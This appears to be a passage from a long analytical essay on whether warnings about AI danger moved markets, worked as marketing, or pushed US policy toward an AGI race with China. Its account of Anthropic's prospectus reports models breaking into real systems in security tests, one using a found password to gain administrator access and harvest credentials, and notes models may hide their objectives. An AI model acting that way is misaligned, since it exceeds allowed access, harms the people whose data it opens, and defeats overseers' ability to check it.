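In February 2026, a bleak essay about AI hurt the share prices of a different set of companies. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm in New York, published the essay on a Sunday and wrote it as a fictional report from June 2028. In the story, AI works so well that companies replace huge numbers of office workers, the laid-off workers stop spending, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 loses 38% of its value. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

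The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by 1.7% the next day, the S&P 500 by 1% and the Nasdaq Composite by 1.1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Several companies that Citrini had named did badly, including Visa and Mastercard. Bacon's *The week when AI changed everything* reports the same of DoorDash and American Express.

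Citrini's essay did not propose slowing AI down, so it comes closer to a pure claim that AI will be powerful and harmful. Investors who believed it had a reason to sell shares in payment and delivery companies, whose fees AI agents might undercut. They might also have bought shares in companies that stood to gain from AI, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell, which shows no general rush to do so. Believing that AI will be powerful can lead people to sell shares in companies it is likely to harm without investing in the companies that build it.

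Citrini's essay warned of an economic crisis rather than extinction, and other news may also have lowered share prices. On the same Monday, Anthropic announced a tool for updating programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use. Shares in IBM, which earns money from the machines that run such programs, fell 13.2%, their worst day since 2000. President Trump was also replacing recently invalidated tariffs with new ones. The falls in the companies that Citrini named are better evidence of its influence than the fall in the Dow, which includes IBM.

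Technology shares fell again that Thursday, after Nvidia reported record sales but gave a forecast that disappointed investors. Bacon concludes that investors were on edge about AI even when the news was good. When investors are that nervous, an essay can set off a fall that other news would have caused a few days later.

### The weeks after the September fall

Some of the September losses were brief. AMD was up 3.48% the next morning, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026), which would have left it about 1% below its price before the essay. The wider market kept falling that day, with the S&P 500 losing another 0.52% and the Nasdaq 0.84%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) links the decline to the expected rise in interest rates.

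Chip shares were doing better by the end of September. European ones were still recovering on 30 September, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIEN IM FOKUS* (2026), and Moadel (2026) calls Intel's month surprisingly strong in *Intel Rises 3% as Chip Contender Caps Off Surprisingly Strong September*. Investors sold again in mid-October because they doubted the AI boom could last, then returned to chip shares on 19 October, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings*.

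Chip shares swung more widely in November. Early in the month they had their worst sell-off since 2020, which *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound* (Moadel, 2026) attributes to a political fear. Later in the month they rose sharply after a chief executive's reinstatement, then lost most of the gain the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*).

Chip shares had also fallen sharply without a famous warning. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the main index of US semiconductor shares fell by that much in early July as investors moved their money into software companies. The same index was down almost 6% on the morning after Amodei's weekend essay. With swings this large, nobody could tell from chip prices in October or November whether the essay still had any effect.

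Private valuations are even less informative over a few weeks, because a private company usually gets a new price only when it sells shares. Investors were evidently still willing to fund AI. The Chinese laboratory Z.AI raised $5 billion on the weekend of Amodei's essay. Anthropic kept to its plan to go public and filed its prospectus in October, although its chief executive had just called for slower progress.

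The $177 billion fall in Nvidia's market value also did not reduce the cash it could spend on research, because a company's bank balance stays the same when one investor sells its shares to another. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, but Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $96 billion and hardly needed to do that. SoftBank's fall might matter more to AGI development, but only if its share price stayed low and left it with less money for OpenAI.

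Share prices can reflect the companies that a warning will inspire years later only if investors expect those companies. Nobody who traded Nvidia shares when *Superintelligence* came out could have foreseen OpenAI or ChatGPT.

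## Whether danger works as a sales pitch

Chip shares fell after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, yet that autumn several writers argued that talk of danger is good for business. They were thinking mainly of investors deciding whether to back OpenAI or Anthropic and of managers deciding whether to buy those companies' products, and less of people who trade Nvidia shares.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Such critics believe a company's boasts about its product and repeat them as warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with what the writer Cory Doctorow calls Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray",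 the inflated claim that Meta can make people buy things. A campaigner who accuses Meta of controlling minds may therefore make advertisers more interested in buying ads from it.

The definition of criti-hype fits outsiders who believe a company's claims. It fits AI less well, because many of the people giving warnings build the product. The host of a Vice podcast about criti-hype listed technologies that could supposedly ruin us all, then added that this is "what people tell you when they're selling something".

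Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI's dangers can help sell it. He reasons that investors, who have put enormous sums into a technology with a speculative business model, will get their money back only if people use it for almost everything. People will do that only if they think it is astonishingly capable, and nothing sounds more capable than a machine that could end civilisation. Such a machine, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Jacob Coxon had insisted in his resignation post that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Serazio answers that they can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it.

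This argument assumes that a technology capable of ending civilisation would also be useful for everyday work, but a virus might end civilisation without being useful at all. The warning advertises AI only to people who think the danger comes from general intelligence, though most of the people giving warnings say that it does.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark after the 2023 extinction statement that "doomsaying is great marketing." He argued that a business that hears how powerful AI is will worry about being left behind, and that governments might likewise worry about falling behind China.

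In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that talk of extinction benefits AI companies in a different way, by drawing attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms and so protecting the companies from regulation. He contrasts them with cigarette companies, whose executives decided in December 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which he says always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

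Cigarette and nuclear companies played down danger because it frightened customers and governments. If AI executives emphasize danger instead, they may have found a new sales strategy, or they may believe what they say.

### What the argument predicts

The critics conflate two claims that need different evidence. One is that executives talk about danger to sell AI. If so, the companies with the most to gain should warn most, and they should warn more when they need money. The other is that talk of danger helps sell AI, whatever the executives intend. If so, investors and customers should be more willing to pay after hearing a warning, no matter who gives it or when, and some should cite the danger as a reason.

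### The companies with the most to gain

Few companies have gained more from AI than Nvidia. Its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven. The table shows what he and other leaders of very large technology companies had said publicly by the end of 2024.

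| Leader | Position on catastrophic risk from AI |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Never worried about it (2023) |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried about AGI showing up" (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos, chairman of Amazon | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" (2018) |
| Tim Cook, Apple | Called for regulation, but did not answer a question about extinction (2023) |
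| Sundar Pichai, Google | Humanity might at some point lose control of the technology (2023) |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | AI is an existential risk (repeatedly since 2014) |

Only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Pichai came closest to doing so, in an interview where he also called AI more profound than fire or electricity. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not.

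Zuckerberg apparently thought warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and brought along Facebook researchers to help persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg was afraid lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were about to harm the world.

A defender of the sales-pitch argument could reply that these companies already had large profits and did not need to frighten anyone into paying for AI, whereas a start-up with no profits has to attract investors with promises about its technology. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign the statement. But not every start-up head warns of danger. Alexander points out that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Demis Hassabis signed even though DeepMind belonged to Google and did not need to find investors.

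People with no company to promote give equally strong warnings. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, began campaigning about AI risk in 2023. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

A person's beliefs about AI seem to be a better predictor of whether they warn about it than what they stand to earn. These beliefs also explain why the heads of AGI start-ups are overrepresented among people who worry about AI. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon is more likely than others both to start a company like OpenAI and to fear what it might build.

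### Warnings and the need for money

In 2015, while he was planning OpenAI and had no money for it, Sam Altman warned often about superintelligence. That June he said publicly that AI would probably destroy the world, but that there would be "great companies" first. His remark is a short version of the pitch that critics describe, though he may have been joking.

Sam Altman's later statements about AI risk do not track OpenAI's need for money. When he addressed Congress in May 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy as areas of concern, and left out extinction. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. OpenAI already had Microsoft's $10 billion, and Anthropic, whose leaders also signed, had announced $450 million in new funding the week before.

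Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic in 2024. Altman had said in November 2023 that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". In September 2024 he published an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, in which the only drawback he described in any detail was disruption to jobs. Nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. In October, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly because he had acquired a reputation as a doomer. The timing of this change would be odd if the two men thought that fear attracted investors.

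A more cynical theory fits these dates better. A founder with no product yet might use fear to attract the first donors and engineers, then stop once he has products to sell and regulators to placate. Altman's record up to 2024 largely fits this pattern, but it would also fit if he had become less worried or had started following his company's lawyers' advice.

Both companies had plenty of customers by 2026, so the warnings that year do not fit that theory. They do fit the simpler idea that companies warn before they ask for money. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next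 decade above 10%. Seymour calls this statement officially sanctioned. Serazio notes that both companies had the prospect of a trillion-dollar IPO.

Amodei had already returned to the dangers of AI in January, though, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, more than four months before the draft filing. Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars by leaving, so he is unlikely to be promoting the company's stock. On the weekend when Altman supported Amodei's call, he also said OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, so his support was presumably not meant to sell shares.

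How badly Anthropic needed money is debatable. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times what it had left, so it could wait some time for new investors but could hardly do without them.

Some people who follow IPOs thought the warnings made the lawyers' work harder. Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and included a spoof prospectus. One risk it listed was that employees free to "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday" might attract political scrutiny.

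### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's real prospectus appeared on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

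In its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company acknowledges this concern among its own staff. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident, and that it may become less able to measure whether its models are safe as they get better at hiding their objectives.

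Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. Four of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

This is poor evidence that Anthropic uses danger to sell shares. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company that leaves one out risks being sued if the harm occurs. Much of the length also comes from ordinary business risks, such as dependence on a few large customers and payments for computing power that Anthropic must make even if demand falls.

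Readers also disagree about how alarming the document is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely for years, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right. No chipmaker or social network has had to mention extinction, so the document is alarming by comparison, but it may be mild next to the views of Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic sounded calmer when asking for money than its chief executive did in his essays. This is the opposite of what the sales-pitch argument predicts, though lawyers may be responsible for the calmer tone.

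A company can also promote itself in parts of its prospectus. Anthropic's founders wrote in their letter to shareholders that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The letter presents the danger as a consequence of the power and is addressed to people with money to invest, so Vinsel's term fits it well. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is drier, telling investors that the company must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI for the benefit of humanity.

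### What investors and customers pay for

Investors in Anthropic have given danger as a reason to invest. Jaan Tallinn, who led its first funding round, wanted to take the place of investors who cared less about safety. But this is the opposite of being attracted to a technology because it is powerful enough to cause extinction. Tallinn thought the technology was too dangerous to leave to others, and he would presumably have been glad to learn that nobody could build it.

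Ordinary shareholders might see the same concern as a drawback. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to humanity could lead some of them to pay less for its shares. An investor who wants only profit values a company less if it may put safety first, however powerful its product.

Serazio's argument is more plausible when applied to customers, but his own research gives it little support. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Such commercials offer to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Companies that buy airtime choose the message they think will sell, so their decision to advertise help with chores suggests that they don't expect danger to attract customers. An extinction warning might still work better as news than as a commercial,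 since people trust a worried scientist more than an advertisement.

Anthropic may also profit from fear more directly. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point", and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Talk of rogue AI could therefore help Anthropic if customers think its models are less likely to go rogue. This would mostly move customers to Anthropic from other AI companies. It would speed up AGI only if it attracted customers who would otherwise have bought no AI, or shifted money to a company that would use it to move faster.

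An experiment could test the effect on investors more directly. Researchers could give professional investors one of three versions of a company's prospectus and ask what they would pay for its shares. The first version would describe a useful product, the second would add that AI will soon be immensely powerful, and the third would add that it might also kill everyone. If criti-hype works as its critics suppose, investors who read the third version should pay more than those who read the first. Comparing the third version with the second would show whether the warning of danger itself raised or lowered what investors would pay.

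### Sincere warnings can still advertise

Alexander calls several cynical explanations for the warnings "clearly false": that companies want to hype their products, distract people from present harms, or get governments to ban their smaller rivals. His best evidence is that the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei's part in the 2013 strategy debate is one example.

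This is a strong reply to the claim that executives invented the danger to raise money, but few of the critics discussed here make that claim. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Calo, who is friends with some signatories of the extinction statement, thinks most of the signatories are genuinely concerned. Even Kayser-Bril, who accuses the industry of talking about danger as a strategy, thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked rather than planning it together in secret.

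A speaker's sincerity doesn't determine how listeners respond to a warning. Suppose a doctor warns that a new slimming drug works so fast that it can stop the heart. The doctor wants people to avoid it, and most will, but some will hear only that it works fast. Listeners would react the same way if the manufacturer were secretly paying the doctor. Finding out whether the warning increased sales would require sales figures.

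Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to their book, that whether executives profit from calling AI dangerous has no bearing on whether it is. They also say they told Altman and Musk, before the two men co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. If so, Altman and Musk knew that the people warning them opposed the plan. They could agree that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, ignore the advice, and start the company anyway.

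## How warnings of catastrophe entered US national security policy

Governments, like founders, can accept a warning that AI will be immensely powerful but ignore the advice that comes with it. The 2023 extinction statement compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war. Its signatories wanted governments to reduce the danger, but a government that sees AI as comparable to nuclear weapons may want to have it first. Between 2021 and 2025, American officials and their advisers repeatedly called for the US to beat China at AI, and one official commission proposed a new Manhattan Project for AI.

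### Rivalry with China before ChatGPT

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used this fear to argue against limits on their technology and for more military spending on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the military, cited China when they asked the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large contracts.

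As early as 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to Transformer, and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's leaders had decided that year that AGI would cost more than donors could supply, so they had an obvious reason to seek government funding. The pitch relied on fear of China and did not require officials to believe that AI itself might kill people.

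In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its 15 members published their final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* states that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners cited China, whose "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", as quoted by The Washington Times (2021). They called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

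Two NSCAI members knew the warnings well. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Eric Horvitz had helped lead the 2009 meeting at Asilomar where AI researchers discussed the dangers of their work. But the commission did not base its case on AGI. Its *AI in Context* describes existing AI as having "narrow and deep competencies", fundamentally different from what people can do.

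The technology industry was more obviously represented. The members also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy, who was about to become Amazon's chief executive. Moore and Microsoft's Horvitz abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*. Two months later, Schmidt was among the investors in Anthropic's first funding round.

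By the time of the pause letter, the race with China was a settled idea in Washington. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*, published a few weeks later, describes how the idea had grown from an occasional talking point into a much more established one.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. ChatGPT came out almost eight weeks later, so it cannot have prompted the restrictions. The Commerce Department said China used such chips for advanced weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had linked advanced computing to national security in a speech earlier that autumn, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

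None of those reasons is about AGI, but some of the officials behind the policy had been thinking about AGI. *Wired*, as cited by Transformer, traced the controls to several people, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, whose careers overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was an early donor to OpenAI, also gave money to the think tank.

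Transformer says the policy came partly from a fear that the first country to reach AGI would permanently dominate the others. Transformer's main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, so it had little to gain from making this connection. Still, shared employers show only that these officials had the chance to pick up such ideas. The officials might have wanted the controls for ordinary military reasons. The United States had already restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 for reasons unrelated to AGI.

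Even if fear of AGI led to the export controls, it's not clear that the controls brought AGI closer. They gave no money to American laboratories and made it harder for Chinese ones to buy chips. Landau-Taylor notes that people who warn about AI are divided between supporters of export controls, who want Western countries to stay ahead, and supporters of a treaty with China.

### Bostrom's vocabulary in the White House

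After ChatGPT, members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI. Transformer lists three ideas that became popular among policymakers: that AGI would come soon, that it would arrive suddenly in a "fast takeoff", and that the first country to have it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom used the last two phrases in *Superintelligence* to explain how a single project, or the machine it built, might take control of the world, which he considered a danger. Policymakers in Washington used the same idea to argue for making sure that the project was American.

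Some of the people who gave the warnings made that argument themselves. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying its rivals advanced chips. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. Matheny was running RAND by then. According to Landau-Taylor, Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10.5 million in 2023 to spend on AI policy at Matheny's discretion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that RAND researchers have also compared AGI to nuclear technology and warned of an arms race over it.

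On 24 October 2024, when Chhabra and Buchanan were both White House advisers, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He told agencies to adopt the technology faster so that America would keep its lead. He also had a government institute test new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Warnings about AI contributed to this testing.

In private, competition with China mattered more to Biden's senior officials. Axios journalists who spoke to them wrote in January 2025 that every conversation "came back to China". Biden mentioned both the dangers of AI and the competition in his farewell address that month. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that without safeguards "AI could spawn new threats", and that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it.

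### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for treating the danger as a reason to race. He published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has improved predictably with more computing power and better algorithms, and on current trends AGI could arrive by about 2027.
2. AGI would then do AI research itself and quickly produce superintelligence.
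3. Superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".
4. China could catch up by building more power stations and data centres and by stealing American algorithms.
5. In a close race, both sides would neglect safety, but a country with a lead of two years could afford to slow down for a few months to make its systems safe.

*Situational Awareness* concludes in its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" that "the United States must win". Its argument makes the danger of AI a reason to go faster. A reader who agrees that superintelligence might escape control, and that only a country with time to spare will be careful, should want the United States to get further ahead.

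A weak point in the argument is that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader eventually gives up some of it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do so, perhaps by delaying for six months at the critical moment. A government that had spent years and trillions of dollars on winning might be unwilling to give up any of its lead.

He expects no treaty because, he writes, if the American and Chinese governments both believed in AGI enough to take its dangers seriously, they would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind for ever. Critics of the warnings could quote him in support, since the racing version of the awareness effect rests on the same premise that governments can't learn that AI is dangerous without learning that it is powerful.

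Aschenbrenner doesn't think essays alone would persuade a government. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will start some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he compares this with the history of the atomic bomb. In his account, Szilard's early warnings met with mockery, and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939 achieved little at first. The government gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and only after months of delay. The full programme began in December 1941, once experiments had convinced most of the scientists and the British government had concluded that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner expects officials to respond to AI in the same way, acting after "the first genuinely terrifying demonstrations".

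He had contact with people who gave warnings. Sharon Goldman (2025) reports in a *Fortune* profile that he co-founded the effective altruism group at Columbia University, worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and then joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control superintelligent AI. Many AI safety researchers felt betrayed by the essay because they thought he had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors.

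*Situational Awareness* is hard to count as evidence that warnings backfire. Aschenbrenner warns in it that AGI could lead to mass death, but he also calls for a race, so officials who read it and wanted to race would have responded as he intended.

Goldman says that national security officials passed the essay around, and Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it online. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought when he read it that some general would say, "This requires action." He later worried that people who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. Goldman doesn't name an official who changed a policy because of it, so the evidence that officials read the essay is much stronger than the evidence that they acted on it.

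The essay's effect on investors is better documented. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at the same time as the essay. Its backers included Daniel Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence that month, and the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by October. One investor, Graham Duncan, said he found the essay "provocative".

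This is one of the few cases where a text about the dangers of AGI demonstrably attracted money. But the fund buys shares in listed companies such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and most of that money goes to the shares' previous owners rather than to anyone building AI. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital". That seems exaggerated, since Nvidia's market value once rose by almost 300 times the fund's size in a single day.

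### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* with 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under this proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which gives orders top priority. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

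The commission cited Chinese progress and the advantage of being first as its reasons for proposing an emergency programme. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. The same chapter acknowledges that the United States was already ahead in AI models, total computing power and the chips that AI needs.

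The commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that stood to gain from larger government contracts for AI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found no evidence of such a race in the commission's full report. The 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America build it. The commission also called OpenAI "a closed model" and referred several times to ChatGPT-3, a product that has never existed.

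Its definition of AGI is also odd, because it combines what most people mean by AGI with superintelligence. The commission wanted systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners asked for an American lead, but their recommendation contains nothing about keeping such a system under control. Aschenbrenner had at least proposed using some of America's lead to work on safety.

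A few months later, an interviewer asked Michael Kuiken, who says he put the idea to his fellow commissioners, whether he had considered the danger that humans might lose control of AGI (Axios, *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). Kuiken began by saying that he would rather the US government had the technology, adding, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He also accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way".

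When Kuiken was asked about losing control of a machine, he answered by comparing its possible owners. Critics of the warnings fear that officials will respond this way. Because he had already made his proposal, the exchange shows only that the danger did not deter him and is no evidence that it gave him the idea.

The commission might have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner. In an essay published five months before the recommendation, he predicted that officials would ask whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project", and he too expected the government to work through contracts with companies. However, the commission had held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, before the essay came out, and Altman had used the same comparison with intelligence officials in 2017. Kuiken did not mention the essay to Axios and said he had told his colleagues to assume that China would surprise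 them.

Some effective altruists thought their movement shared the blame. In a discussion on their forum titled *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one person wrote that they had "spent all day crying about this" and that the movement had contributed to it. Others disputed the movement's role.

Other writers soon cited the commission and the essay together. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might build superintelligence without China stealing or sabotaging it, cites the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and *Situational Awareness* on the same page. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" with which the free world could "both win the AGI race and avert existential risks". The article plainly takes the phrase "existential risks"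 from people who gave warnings, most of whom would be dismayed to see it used in a call to win a race.

Congress did not set up the programme, and by March 2026 the commission itself had turned to other subjects. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the definition of AGI in a glossary but is about how freely available AI models help Chinese factories.

### DeepSeek, *AI 2027* and the AI Action Plan

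The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks then said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, but Trump could hardly have been responding to a model released that day. Kuiken also used DeepSeek to support a proposal he had made months earlier. R1 made the race with China seem more urgent and gave people who already wanted to race a strong example to cite.

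*AI 2027*, published that April, imagines a race between American and Chinese projects in which a hurried American company loses control of its AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that *AI 2027* predicts this race without endorsing it. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance worried that China would continue and that Americans would end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

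Vance had read *AI 2027*, one of the best-known warnings of the year, and still answered in terms of China. The warning probably didn't make him think this way, since he had told a summit in Paris in February, two months before it came out, that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". If *AI 2027* affected him at all, it may have made him take the idea of a pause more seriously, because he treated it as a real question in May.

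The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with "Winning the Race" in the title. It wanted fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more AI in the Pentagon, arguing that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It also told agencies to test powerful models for their ability to help people make weapons, so some of the concerns behind Biden's memorandum survived.

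Companies lobbied hard over the plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, in which the company used the race with China to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The day after Trump's inauguration, the chief executive of Scale AI had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War". Two of Trump's top AI appointees, Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan, had previously worked for Scale AI and Andreessen Horowitz, respectively.

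Marcus thinks that people who proclaimed AGI was near helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. But Krishnan, a White House adviser, wanted America to win the race even though he has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His position is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the racing claim.

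Opponents of the warnings have also borrowed the language of risk to argue against restraints on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". When California considered its safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, a website funded by his firm said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

### Which causes fit the documents

The table compares the main documents by the reasons their authors gave and by the people around them.

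| Document | Main reasons given | Links to people who gave warnings | Company interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI report, March 2021 | China's plans and progress | Matheny and Horvitz were members | Executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were members |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese weapons and human rights abuses | Matheny and his former colleagues | Chipmakers lost sales |
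| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Trends in AI progress, military advantage and safety | Aschenbrenner came from the safety movement | He started a fund to invest in AI |
| Security memorandum, October 2024 | Keeping America's lead and preventing misuse | Chhabra and Buchanan advised the White House | AI companies gained a larger customer |
| USCC recommendation, November 2024 | Chinese progress and the advantage of being first | None that Kuiken mentioned | Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive |
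| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Winning the race and global dominance | Few known | Heavy lobbying, and officials from the industry |

Rivalry with China could explain every row except perhaps the essay, and it predates nearly all of the famous AI systems. ChatGPT cannot explain the first two documents, but it is a good explanation for why officials began to discuss AGI in 2023. Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI went that year from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings. The extinction statement also came out that year, so the effects of ChatGPT and the warnings are as hard to separate here as in the investment figures.

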